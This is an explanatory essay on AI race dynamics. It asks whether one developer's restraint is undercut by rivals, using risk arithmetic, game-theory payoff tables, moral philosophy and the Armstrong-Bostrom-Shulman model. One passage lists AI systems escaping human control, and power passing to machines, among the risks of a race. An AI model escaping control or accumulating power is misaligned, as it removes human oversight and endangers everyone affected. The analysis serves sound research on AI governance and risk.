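# When one AI developer's restraint lets a less careful rival build the same capability: race models and evidence

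## The argument that holding back hands a capability to someone less careful

In debates about technology races, restraint means choosing not to build a capability, building it more slowly, or building it without releasing it. The usual objection is that restraint by a single developer achieves nothing, or does harm, because a rival will build the same thing with fewer precautions. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, applied this argument to countries when he told the US Senate in May 2023 that one peril of regulating AI was slowing American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". In an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz quotes this alongside similar warnings from other technology executives.

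AI companies make the same case about each other. Katja Grace summarized it in Time in 2023, before questioning it: if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one may end up controlling the future. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a version in its scaling policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Weapons scientists used the argument before the AI industry existed, and philosophers were criticizing it by the 1970s.

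### What the argument has to assume

Spelled out, it needs four premises:

- A rival will reach the capability anyway, and soon.
- The rival will take fewer precautions.
- A developer that holds back loses influence over how the technology turns out.
- Going first lowers the total danger.

People who make the argument tend to defend its claims about the rival and leave the others unstated. But any of the four claims can be false while the others are true. For instance, if the rival is certain to build the capability and is just as careful, restraint may be futile but do no harm.

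The belief that a rival is close behind was wrong in at least two important cases. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the physicist Leo Szilárd and the defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, covers the American atomic bomb project of 1939–1945 and the missile build-up of 1957–1962. Participants in both thought they were racing a totalitarian enemy, but the Nazis decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, and the Soviets decided against a build-up of intercontinental missiles in 1958. The Americans were mostly speeding up a dangerous technology by themselves. These two cases were chosen because the belief was wrong, so they can't show how often such beliefs are wrong, but they do show that able and well-meaning people can be badly mistaken about a rival's plans.

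Mateusz finds the same weakness in the claim that China would race for decisive AI power whatever the United States did. A US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report cited no evidence that the Chinese government planned to seek a decisive advantage through such technology. As of early 2025, Mateusz judged that China was more interested in particular applications of AI, and warned that the American programme could itself start a race.

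AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes between two situations that both get called a "race": one in which many people are building AI very fast, and one in which going very fast is the best selfish move. Only the second would justify treating rivals as impossible to persuade, so haste on all sides is not enough to justify it.

The premise that the rival will be less careful usually rests on an assumed safety-speed trade-off, in which precautions take time or reduce performance and so slow a careful developer down. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, says that organisations racing to be first let their safety standards slip. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) includes the trade-off in a formal model of two states, each of which can skip precautions to win.

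If precautions slow a developer down, a careful developer that wants to go first has to give some of them up, which makes it less careful than the argument assumes. Each side in a race may also expect its own AI development to be safer than its competitor's, and they can't both be right. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes on this in a personal capacity, lists this expectation among the motives for racing.

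### Not building, building slowly, not releasing

What a rival has to do in order to replace the missing capability depends on what the first developer held back.

When a developer declines to build a capability, its rivals have to do the work themselves. Carlsmith calls the extreme form of this restraint dropping out of the race, and its obvious weakness is that the developers who stay in still pose the danger. A developer that drops out can still do safety research and share it freely, and may have more resources for it than before. But its engineers and investors will go elsewhere. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, noted that replacement in the job market runs along a chain, because the person who fills one vacancy leaves another. Closing a project sets off a similar chain. The staff may join a competitor and speed it up, or they may do something harmless, and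 the effect of the restraint depends on which they do.

A developer that builds more slowly won't necessarily be replaced by a rival. That depends on its lead, the gap between the most advanced developer and the next. A developer six months ahead can spend four of those months on testing and still finish first. Carlsmith calls this burning a lead. But the developer can delay only as long as its lead lasts, which may not be long if everyone is rushing to build up a lead to burn later.

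If a developer builds a capability but keeps it in-house, a rival has only to release something comparable, and customers who wanted the first product will take the rival's. Thieves can still steal the unreleased system, staff can misuse it, and competitors who hear of it learn that it can be built. Withholding a release therefore protects mainly against dangers from public use and does little about those that come from the system's existence.

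All of these can be unilateral, meaning that one developer holds back with no assurance that the others will. The argument about careless rivals has much less force against joint restraint, which all the leading developers follow or are bound by.

### The arithmetic

Let *a* be the chance of disaster if the careful developer builds the capability, *b* the chance of disaster if the rival builds it, and *q* the chance that the rival builds it even if the careful developer holds back. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 5% and *b* is 15%.

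Suppose first that only one of the two ever proceeds. Going ahead then carries a risk of *a*, and holding back carries *q* × *b*. Restraint lowers the risk when

*q* × *b* < *a*

which with these numbers means when *q* is below one third. If the rival has an even chance of getting there, holding back leaves a risk of 7.5%, against 5% for going ahead, and the argument for proceeding wins. On this version everything turns on how likely the rival is and how much more dangerous.

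But building a capability first does not usually stop someone else from building it second. Drop that assumption, and let the rival arrive in any case. If the careful developer goes first, the world now runs both risks. Provided that the two failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.95 × 0.85 = 19.25%

If the developer holds back, the risk is 15%. Going first raises it by more than four percentage points, even though this example follows the argument in treating the rival as certain to build the capability and three times as dangerous as the developer.

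To reverse that, the careful developer's going first has to make the rival safer. The rival's risk must fall from 15% to below (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*), which is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 10.5%. The careful developer would have to cut the risk from a company it does not control by nearly a third. Going first might do this if the rival copies the leader's safety methods, if the leader uses its position to win rules that bind everyone, or if the first system helps defend against the second. Each of these possibilities needs its own evidence. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that going first lowers the total danger. Lost influence matters to the calculation only to the extent that it would have lowered the rival's 15% risk.

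The threshold moves when the assumptions do, and mostly in one direction:

- If the rival has a 70% chance of arriving, whoever goes first, holding back leaves a risk of 10.5%. Going first then pays only if the rival's risk falls to about 8.3%.
- If hurrying raises the careful developer's own risk from 5% to 8%, a rival that is certain to arrive must come down to about 7.6%.
- If restraint takes some pressure off the rival, so that its risk drops from 15% to 12% without anyone going first, the figure to beat is about 7.4%.

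Correlated failures strengthen the case for going first. If the careful developer's system would fail only when the rival's would too, going first adds nothing to the 15%, and any resulting improvement in the rival's precautions makes going first worthwhile. How strongly the failures would be correlated is an open question. Two laboratories using similar methods might make the same fatal mistake, but thefts and accidents at one need not be related to those at the other.

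Building a capability first can also affect whether rivals try to build it. It might discourage them, or it might equally show them what is possible and frighten them into trying. Mateusz cites the Soviet bomb, which followed the Manhattan Project and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as a case of a rival being spurred on.

These calculations leave out the wish to win for its own sake. A government may accept a higher chance of disaster because it prefers its own victory to a rival's. That is a possible reason to race, but it is different from the argument that racing is safer.

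### "Anyway" and what the rival is responding to

The rival's conduct is an estimate in the arithmetic, but game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, models it as a choice. The basic idea of game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

Carlsmith gives an example with two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If one's own country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the competitor does, it is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. Someone who is sure that the competitor will rush has a reason to rush too, since 50% is better than 60%. Someone who is sure that the competitor will go slowly would be raising the risk from 10% to 50%. Both countries rushing can be a Nash equilibrium, then, and so can both going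 slowly. To say that the rival will build it "anyway" is to assume that the players have already settled into the bad one. (In a prisoner's dilemma they would have no other, but a race need not be one.)

The comparison of 50% with 60% again rests on the assumption that only the first side to finish matters. Carlsmith also considers the case where each side's rushing adds to the other's risk, because their failures don't fully coincide. Going slowly can then become the only equilibrium, if the prize for winning is too small to make up for the danger.

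Expectations about what others will do matter a great deal here, and people may act on them without much calculation. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. It allows a "grain of truth" in the cynical explanation that engineers work on it anyway because they assume someone else will if they don't.

### The moral version

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined that excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His main example is a scientist considering a job in chemical weapons research. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but reasons, correctly, that someone else will take the job. Glover observes that this reasoning would excuse almost anything, since there is always another candidate to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. He adds that anyone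 who judges acts by their consequences will find it surprisingly hard to refute.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't refute the argument. A fair description of the scientist's act has to include the fact that an equally qualified person is waiting to step in. With that fact included, asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about one person. Omitting it can lead to terrible advice. Glover notes that a state in a nuclear stand-off that ignored how other states would react might conclude that it ought to disarm, and bring about its own destruction.

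Side effects do sometimes defeat the excuse. A scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Refusals also influence colleagues. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He calls some of these effects spirals because they reinforce themselves. For example, a small political party that loses votes looks hopeless, and so loses more. He is also doubtful about the scientist who takes the job intending to do it badly, because constant pretence at work is hard to keep out of the rest of one's life.

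Glover concedes that the side effects of refusing may be slight. An obscure scientist with a family to feed may change nothing by refusing, whereas a refusal from someone like Bertrand Russell would have been news. Where refusing would have no side effects, Glover accepts the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. He considers Solzhenitsyn's principle that evil may come into the world, but not through me, and objects that other people usually suffer the consequences of following it. Carlsmith is more open to the principle, and lists among the reasons for dropping out of a race the conviction that one must not destroy humanity oneself, even if someone else is going to.

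A leading AI developer is surely closer to Russell than to the obscure scientist. Leading developers are few and their decisions make news, so the side effects that Glover thought decisive in some cases ought to be large. Those effects could go either way, since a prominent company sets an example by racing as well as by holding back.

The weapons job also differs from a technology race because there is only one post, which makes the excuse look stronger than it would in a race. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, makes the strongest case for taking such posts. An altruistic engineer who joins a petrochemical company, emits no more carbon than the person who would otherwise have been hired, and gives away much of the salary has left nobody worse off and some people better off. MacAskill also discusses Bernard Williams's example of George, whose refusal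 of a chemical weapons job would let in a more zealous man, and grants that George's deep commitments may still give him a reason to refuse. In both cases, taking the job keeps the other person out of it, as *q* × *b* < *a* assumes. A race to build AI has no fixed number of places, so a less careful developer can still enter after a more careful one has joined.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave another argument against this excuse. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that his own shot made no difference. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, and proposed that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. Two developers who both build a capability, and who each say, perhaps truthfully, that the other would have built it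 anyway, are in the same position as the two shooters.

Parfit later withdrew this. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he decided that the appeal to sets of acts had been a mistake and that it is enough to ask what each person could expect from his own act. His replacement view fits the race better. In some situations, holding back alone can't make the outcome worse, and will make it better if enough others do the same. One should then hold back if there is any chance that they will. In other situations, holding back alone does damage, and each party has to predict what the rest will do. A developer's situation depends, as before, on how much safer the rival would be if the developer went first. Holding back alone adds no danger if going first would not have made the rival any safer, but it does damage if going first would have brought the rival's risk well below 10.5%.

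### Checking for replacement

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours once taught its readers that they could largely discount the harm they did in a job if somebody else would otherwise take it. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) retracted this advice and apologised for it. Often there is no suitable substitute and the post stays empty, and when there is one, the second choice may be much less able than the first. Partial replacement doesn't make the harm negligible either, because half of a large harm is still large. Similarly, when one developer declines to build a capability, whether another will build it is an empirical question.

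Replacement means that a rival builds or releases what another developer held back. Checking for it requires identifying the capability, who matched it and when. Undercutting is replacement that either happens sooner because of the restraint or comes with weaker precautions than the first developer would have taken.

Imagine a company that withholds a model because it is too good at breaking into computers:

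- Nobody matches the model for two years. There has been no replacement in that time.
- A competitor releases an equivalent after nine months, on a schedule fixed long before, with testing and access limits just as strict. That is replacement, but the competitor has not undercut anything, and the world has had nine months to repair its software.
- The competitor releases on the same day without the testing. Now it has undercut the restraint.
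- The competitor takes on engineers who left in frustration, and finishes three months earlier than it otherwise would have. This is undercutting too, however good the precautions.

The hard part is showing that one developer's restraint led the rival to build the capability. A rival that releases soon after another company pauses may have been about to release anyway. Better evidence would be that the rival changed its plans after the pause was announced, or that staff, money or customers moved to it. The two developers' precautions are easier to compare when both publish their tests.

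Restraint can be the right choice even when a rival undercuts it. In the arithmetic example, the rival is certain to build the capability and carries a 15% risk, compared with the careful developer's 5%, so it undercuts the restraint under any reading of the definition. Yet holding back leaves the total risk at 15%, while going first without making the rival safer would raise it to 19.25%.

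## What kind of game a race is

Whether a rival will race regardless of what anyone else does depends on what it gains by racing. A table for two developers, each of which either races or holds back, is the simplest way to show this. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built one for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Their players are countries, but the same table works for two companies. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

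### The payoff table

Four quantities go into it:

- *A*, the value of getting there first.
- *B*, the value of getting there second.
- *x*, the chance that a developer that holds back still beats one that races. It is less than one half.
- *c*, the cost of the extra danger, which both developers bear if either of them races.

When both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first.

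Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 20% and *c* is 10. If both hold back, each expects the average of 100 and 20, which is 60. If both race, each expects 60 − 10 = 50. A developer that races alone has an 80% chance of finishing first, so it expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 10 = 74, and the one that holds back expects 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 26. In each cell below, the first number is the developer's payoff and the second is the rival's.

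| *c* = 10 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **Developer races** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A developer gains 14 by racing if its rival holds back (74 instead of 60) and 24 if its rival races (50 instead of 26). So both race and get 50 each, though each would get 60 if both held back.

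Now raise the cost of disaster to 40 and leave everything else alone.

| *c* = 40 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| **Developer races** | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

Racing still gains a developer 24 if its rival races, but it now loses 16 if the rival holds back. Each developer should therefore do what it expects the other to do, and there are two Nash equilibria, one where both race and one where both hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game".

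Only one comparison separates the two games: the payoff from racing alone against the payoff when both hold back. If racing alone pays more, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it pays less, a stag hunt. In symbols, it is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the amount that racing adds to a developer's expected prize, here 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the game changes when *c* passes 24. The cost of disaster doesn't affect the choice against a rival that races, because both developers bear it anyway.

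Developers seldom know what a rival will do. If a developer believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, then under the payoffs in the table, holding back is the better choice when *p* is greater than 24 / *c*, where *c* is the disaster cost. With a disaster cost of 40, the developer must be more than 60% confident that its rival will hold back. With a cost of 80, it must be more than 30% confident. With a cost of 10, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is 240%, so no level of confidence is high enough.

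### What RAND's model assumes and finds

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two countries will build AGI. Each country chooses once, at the same time as the other, and its companies follow that choice. A country speeds up by moving resources away from reducing risk. Both countries have the same information and agree on how large the prize and the danger are.

The paper finds that, despite its title, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the gain from racing exceeds the shared cost. Otherwise, it is a coordination game. The paper gives no figures for the gain or the cost, so its model can't show which game the United States and China are in.

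Whether unilateral restraint helps depends heavily on the assumption about shared cost. The two payoffs add up to 100 in the first table and 40 in the second, whether one developer races or both do. In the model, a developer that holds back alone makes the world no safer and loses 24 to its rival, but this follows from assuming that a single racer does all the damage. The model also treats the two racers as equally dangerous, so it doesn't support the claim that a careful developer should go first.

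In a second version the countries keep investing, round after round, until AGI arrives. Each picks one pace and keeps to it. Let *p* now stand for the chance that a given round passes without AGI, *C* for what a country earns in such a round when both hold back, and *F* for what it earns if it races alone. Mutual restraint is then stable when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

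Take the first table, where racing alone gained 14. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint holds as long as it earns at least 1.6 more per round than racing alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 14 more. A distant prize therefore makes restraint easier, provided that careful development pays better in the meantime. It might, if customers prefer careful products. If racing alone also brings in more money along the way, this route out of the dilemma is closed. (Countries that can punish each other for past acceleration have further options, which models of repeated play explore.)

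In all of these versions, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the danger and a way to verify what the other side is doing. They also list changes that might alter the game, such as an advantage to coming second or small accidents that turn the public against the country that is rushing.

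### If a second racer adds to the danger

Another item on their list is that two racers may be more dangerous than one, which bears directly on whether one developer's restraint does any good. In the previous section's example, the chance of disaster rose from 15% to 19.25% when a careful developer entered the race against a rival that was certain to go ahead.

In the tables above, racing adds 24 to a developer's expected prize whatever the rival does. The developer should compare that 24 with the damage the first racer does if the rival is not racing, or with the extra damage a second racer does if the rival already is. Each comparison can go either way, so there are four possible games.

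| Cost of the first racer | Extra cost of the second | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 24 | Below 24 | Prisoner's dilemma: both race |
| Above 24 | Below 24 | Stag hunt: both race or both hold back |
| Below 24 | Above 24 | Chicken: one races and the other holds back |
| Above 24 | Above 24 | Both hold back, whatever the other does |

In chicken, each player wants to do the opposite of the other. A race can take this form without any odd assumptions if the second racer does much more damage than the first. Suppose the first does 10 units of damage and the second another 30. A developer whose rival races then gets 26 by holding back and 20 by racing too. It should hold back even though its rival will build the capability, and even though it would have raced if the rival had held back. Abraham and colleagues set this game aside because in their model it would require odd assumptions, such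 as racing being good for the world.

### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race is not a prisoner's dilemma, even for a country that cares only about itself. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing assume. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. They then lower two of the payoffs.

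The payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1, because a race raises several largely separate risks. AI systems might escape human control, or whoever controls them might misuse them. A country afraid of losing might start a war to prevent it. Rapid disruptions might pile up until societies break down, or people might hand over power to machines little by little. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, directly addresses only the first risk. A race also leaves less time for that research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems.

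This change alone does not affect the choice. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the outcome is worse.

The important change is the second, which lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make it because winning may be worth less than it seems. The prize is supposed to be a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead great enough to dominate the world, but a country that is only slightly ahead may not have one. Its rivals can steal the finished model, train their own models on its answers, or sabotage its data centres. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the leading country may also lose control of the systems that were supposed to give it the advantage.

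A lone racer now gets 3, the same as when neither country races, and the authors conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only because racing ties with holding back when the rival holds back. When the rival races, a country still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so with these payoffs it would never do worse by racing.

Their argument is better than their table, though, because they accept that most of the risks are already present when only one side races but subtract them only when both do. If they also subtracted these risks from the lone racer's payoff, it would fall below 3 and the game would be a stag hunt.

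They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think no country can be certain of that. Racing can also lead a rival to race. In 2025 they saw little sign that a race had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still doubt that China is in such a race, as Mateusz did in early 2025. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which a country determined to win would be unlikely to do. These arguments concern governments, and companies may be racing each other even if their governments are not.

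Carlsmith reaches the stag hunt more directly, with the two-country example described earlier (a 10% risk of extinction if both go slowly, 50% if one's own country rushes alone). How a government should choose depends on what it thinks of its rival. Score extinction as 0, a surviving world led by one's own country as 100, and a surviving world led by the rival as *v*. If both go slowly, suppose the result is worth something halfway between the last two. Rushing alone is then worth 50, and going slowly together is worth

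0.9 × (100 + *v*) / 2

which is higher whenever *v* is above about 11. A government would have to regard life under its rival as nearly as bad as extinction before it preferred to rush. Some officials might. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that an AI race could revive the reasoning behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

The result is very different for a government that thinks the technology is fairly safe. If rushing alone carries a 10% risk and going slowly together still carries 5%, *v* has to be above 89 for restraint to be the better choice. Such a government is in a prisoner's dilemma unless it hardly cares who comes first. So people who disagree about which game this is may be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is and how much of the danger a slower pace would remove.

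In a stag hunt, a single player who doesn't believe in the danger can stop everyone from cooperating. Carlsmith points out that such a player will race whatever the others do and won't want an agreement. In the tables, a developer that believes *c* is zero expects 60 when both hold back and 60 when both race, so it gains nothing from an agreement, while it expects 84 from racing alone. Even if its rival believes *c* is 40, the rival will see that the developer is going to race, and will race too.

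This is one reason Carlsmith separates unilateral restraint, which he calls "individual", from joint restraint, which he calls "collective". He is more hopeful about collective restraint through regulation within a country than about restraint between countries, because national governments already exist to solve this kind of problem and there is no world government. In the first table, a fine of 15 for racing would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A fine of 25 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, even for a developer that did not care about the danger.

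### The trap with many competitors

With many competitors, restraint can fail in another way: those who practise it may not survive. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, calls such situations multipolar traps, and takes the name Moloch for the force behind them from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. They develop in steps:

1. Many competitors are after the same thing, such as profit or food.
2. One of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else that they all value.
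3. Those who make the sacrifice do well, and those who refuse lose ground and eventually disappear.
4. When every survivor has made the sacrifice, none of them has an edge any more, and what they gave up is gone.

Then the next opportunity comes along, and the process repeats.

In one of Alexander's examples, a few rats reach an island where food is plentiful, and they spend their leisure making art. After some generations the island is full. Rats that give up art to look for food leave more descendants, until no artists remain. A group that limits its births to prevent overcrowding also disappears, because its neighbours don't limit theirs. In another example, a clothing manufacturer would like to pay workers more but would have to raise prices to do so, and cheaper rivals would then take the customers. Many of those rivals may want to raise wages too, but each would lose customers by doing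 so first.

In the payoff table, restraint fails because racing is the better choice. In the trap, it can fail even if most competitors choose restraint, because the few who don't will replace them. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and that competitors who were only 95% selfish could escape. This small amount of generosity may be enough for manufacturers who can talk to each other, but it wouldn't save the rats, because the more generous ones would still leave fewer descendants.

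Alexander also explains why life isn't already as bad as this reasoning implies. Spare resources let competitors survive despite some waste, as on the newly settled island. Physical limits make some sacrifices useless: a slave owner who doesn't let slaves eat or sleep gets less work out of them. Companies and politicians often have to please people in order to win. And competitors can coordinate, which takes an agreement and some way of enforcing it. He expects technology to weaken the first three, which leaves coordination.

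The few large companies that build the most advanced AI only partly meet these conditions. Cutting precautions gives a company an edge if the safety-speed trade-off holds. Customers will punish a company for an unreliable product, but they have much less reason to punish it for a small risk to the whole world, so market pressure mainly protects the precautions that keep products reliable.

It is less clear that a company which refuses to cut them will disappear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the argument that catching up in AI is easier than pushing ahead, partly because a follower can learn from the leader's models. Unlike the rats, a company that pauses for some months might then recover, if its investors and staff wait for it.

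The number of developers also matters. Carlsmith notes that advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power from a very specific supply chain. This keeps the field small enough for companies to watch each other and for governments to regulate them. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though probably few of them had the means to compete with the leading developers. As methods improve, less hardware will be needed, and more projects might be able to compete. That would increase the risk if a single racer is enough to cause the danger. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten.

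At present, then, the leading companies are closer to a milder situation that Alexander also describes, in which competition is too weak to destroy those who refuse to go along, but nobody gains by changing first. His example is scientists who know of a better statistical method but wait for others to adopt it, because anyone who adopts it alone will get less striking results. A handful of companies in that position could get out of it by changing together.

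### Restraint as a signal

One developer may be able to start this by holding back in a way that changes what its rivals expect. Announcing that it will hold back is not enough. In the second table, a developer does better when its rival holds back, whether it plans to hold back itself (60 instead of −4) or to race (44 instead of 20). It would therefore make the announcement in either case, so the rival learns nothing about its plans from the announcement.

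A signal carries information when it costs the sender something. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) sorts these costs into categories. There, restraint means that the United States would not use an overwhelming advantage from AI to threaten the survival of other countries. The categories apply just as well to a developer that wants to show it will go slowly.

*Tying hands* means arranging to suffer a loss later if one breaks one's word. Suppose a developer promises to hold back, so publicly that breaking the promise would lose it customers and staff worth 30. In the second table, racing would now bring it 14 instead of 44 if its rival holds back, and −10 instead of 20 if its rival races. Holding back is better in both cases (60 and −4). The rival can work this out and be sure the developer will hold back. The rival would then get 60 for holding back and 44 for racing, so it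 holds back too, even though it made no promise.

The same promise fails in the first table. It binds the developer just as firmly, but the rival now gets 60 for holding back and 74 for racing, so it races and leaves the developer with 26. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the rival's choice doesn't depend on what it expects the developer to do, so even a convincing signal of restraint can't change that choice. For both to hold back, the rival would have to be bound as well.

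*Sunk costs* are costs that a developer incurs immediately, whatever it does later. They work only if a developer that secretly meant to race would be unwilling to bear them. Patell and Guest think they are a poor way to reassure anyone about an overwhelming advantage, because an aggressive state gains even more from being trusted than a peaceful one does, and so will willingly bear them.

Sunk costs can work better as signals when the prizes are smaller. Suppose one developer counts disaster as a loss of 40, while another counts it as a loss of 10 and intends to race. If the rival trusts the first developer and holds back, that developer gets 60 instead of 20, a gain of 40. The same trust gets the second developer 74 instead of 50, a gain of 24. A visible sacrifice worth 30, perhaps a long delay to a profitable product, is therefore worthwhile only for the first developer, and a rival that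 sees it can infer which type it faces.

These results depend on the size of the prize. If being first were worth 1,000 instead of 100, racing would add 294 to a developer's expected winnings, and a promise backed by a penalty of 30 would not be credible. Patell and Guest call a version of this the power shift problem, in which a penalty that seems heavy today may seem trivial to whoever holds the new technology. There is also a type shift problem, since the people who made a promise may be replaced or change their minds. As a partial remedy, they suggest placing assets in escrow, to be forfeited if the developer breaks its promise, because that doesn't rely on anyone being willing to punish it later. They also point out that a rival need not be fully convinced. In the second table, raising its confidence from 50% to 65% would be enough to change its choice.

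Rendall and colleagues propose giving away safety research as another signal. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing this kind of research requires little sacrifice, so a country that meant to race might do it too, and a suspicious rival would learn little about its intentions. But the research can make the rival's own work safer, which is useful even if the rival keeps racing.

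## Models in which each developer sets its level of safety once

In the games described so far, a developer either races or holds back. Real developers also decide how long to test a system, how many researchers to take off capability work, and how much delay to accept. Several models therefore let each developer choose its level of safety from a continuous scale. It chooses once, and the race then runs to its end. Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, but the early models do not include a disaster that harms the losers along with the winner.

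### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote the model that others have since extended. Its rules are short:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
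- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Nobody else's AI matters.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*.

Enmity, written *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

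The model represents the trade-off between safety and speed in the score, where each unit of safety cancels one unit of capability. The maximum *μ* therefore determines how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. A team that abandons every precaution gains very little on most of its rivals when *μ* is 10, but a weak and reckless team can easily beat a strong and careful one when *μ* is 0.5.

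### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability, and one is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by going below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth at most about *s* − *D* to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival will let the leader win as long as

*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D* / *e*. The leader's own payoff is *s*, so it wants to win with as much safety as it can. It picks *D* / *e*, or 1 if *D* / *e* is more than 1. A lead at least as large as the enmity buys total safety, and a dead heat buys none. With more than two teams, *D* is the gap between the best and the second best.

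With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader picks a safety level of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Under Armstrong and colleagues' rules, if the leader refuses to go that low and the rival can see this choice and respond to it, the rival wins and gives up only as much safety as it has to. They don't discuss this case themselves.

| Leader's safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff |
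|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Leader | 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | Rival | just under 0.3 | about 70% | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | Rival | just under 0.5 | about 50% | 0.20 |
| 1 | Rival | just under 0.7 | about 30% | 0.28 |

The risk is highest when the leader sets its safety level slightly above the most it can choose and still win. If its level is just above 0.5, it loses to a rival just above 0.2, and the risk jumps from 50% to almost 80%. As the leader becomes more careful, the rival can also be more careful and still win, always staying 0.3 below the leader. The risk is back to 50% when the leader's level reaches 0.8, and it falls to 30% when the leader chooses total safety.

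In the bottom row, the rival replaces the leader, but the result is safer than if the leader had won. The rival builds at a safety level of 0.7. The leader wanted a level of 1 but would have had to build at 0.5 to win.

The leader still has a selfish reason to race, since it gets 0.50 by winning and 0.28 by holding back on principle. That depends on its enmity, which is how much it minds losing. If its enmity were below about 0.29, the leader would rather lose to a rival with a safety level of 0.7 than win with a safety level of 0.5.

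In this model, insisting on total safety and losing is less risky than playing to win only if the rival is close behind. If the leader insists and loses, the rival wins with a safety level of 1 − *D*, where *D* is the size of the lead, so the risk is *D*. If the leader plays to win, the risk is 1 − *D* / *e*, where *e* is the enmity. With an enmity of 0.6, insisting is safer whenever the lead is below 0.375. A leader ahead by only 0.1 would have to accept a risk of 83% to win, but could reduce it to 10% by insisting on total safety. A leader ahead by 0.5 can win with a risk of 17%, and insisting would raise it to 50%.

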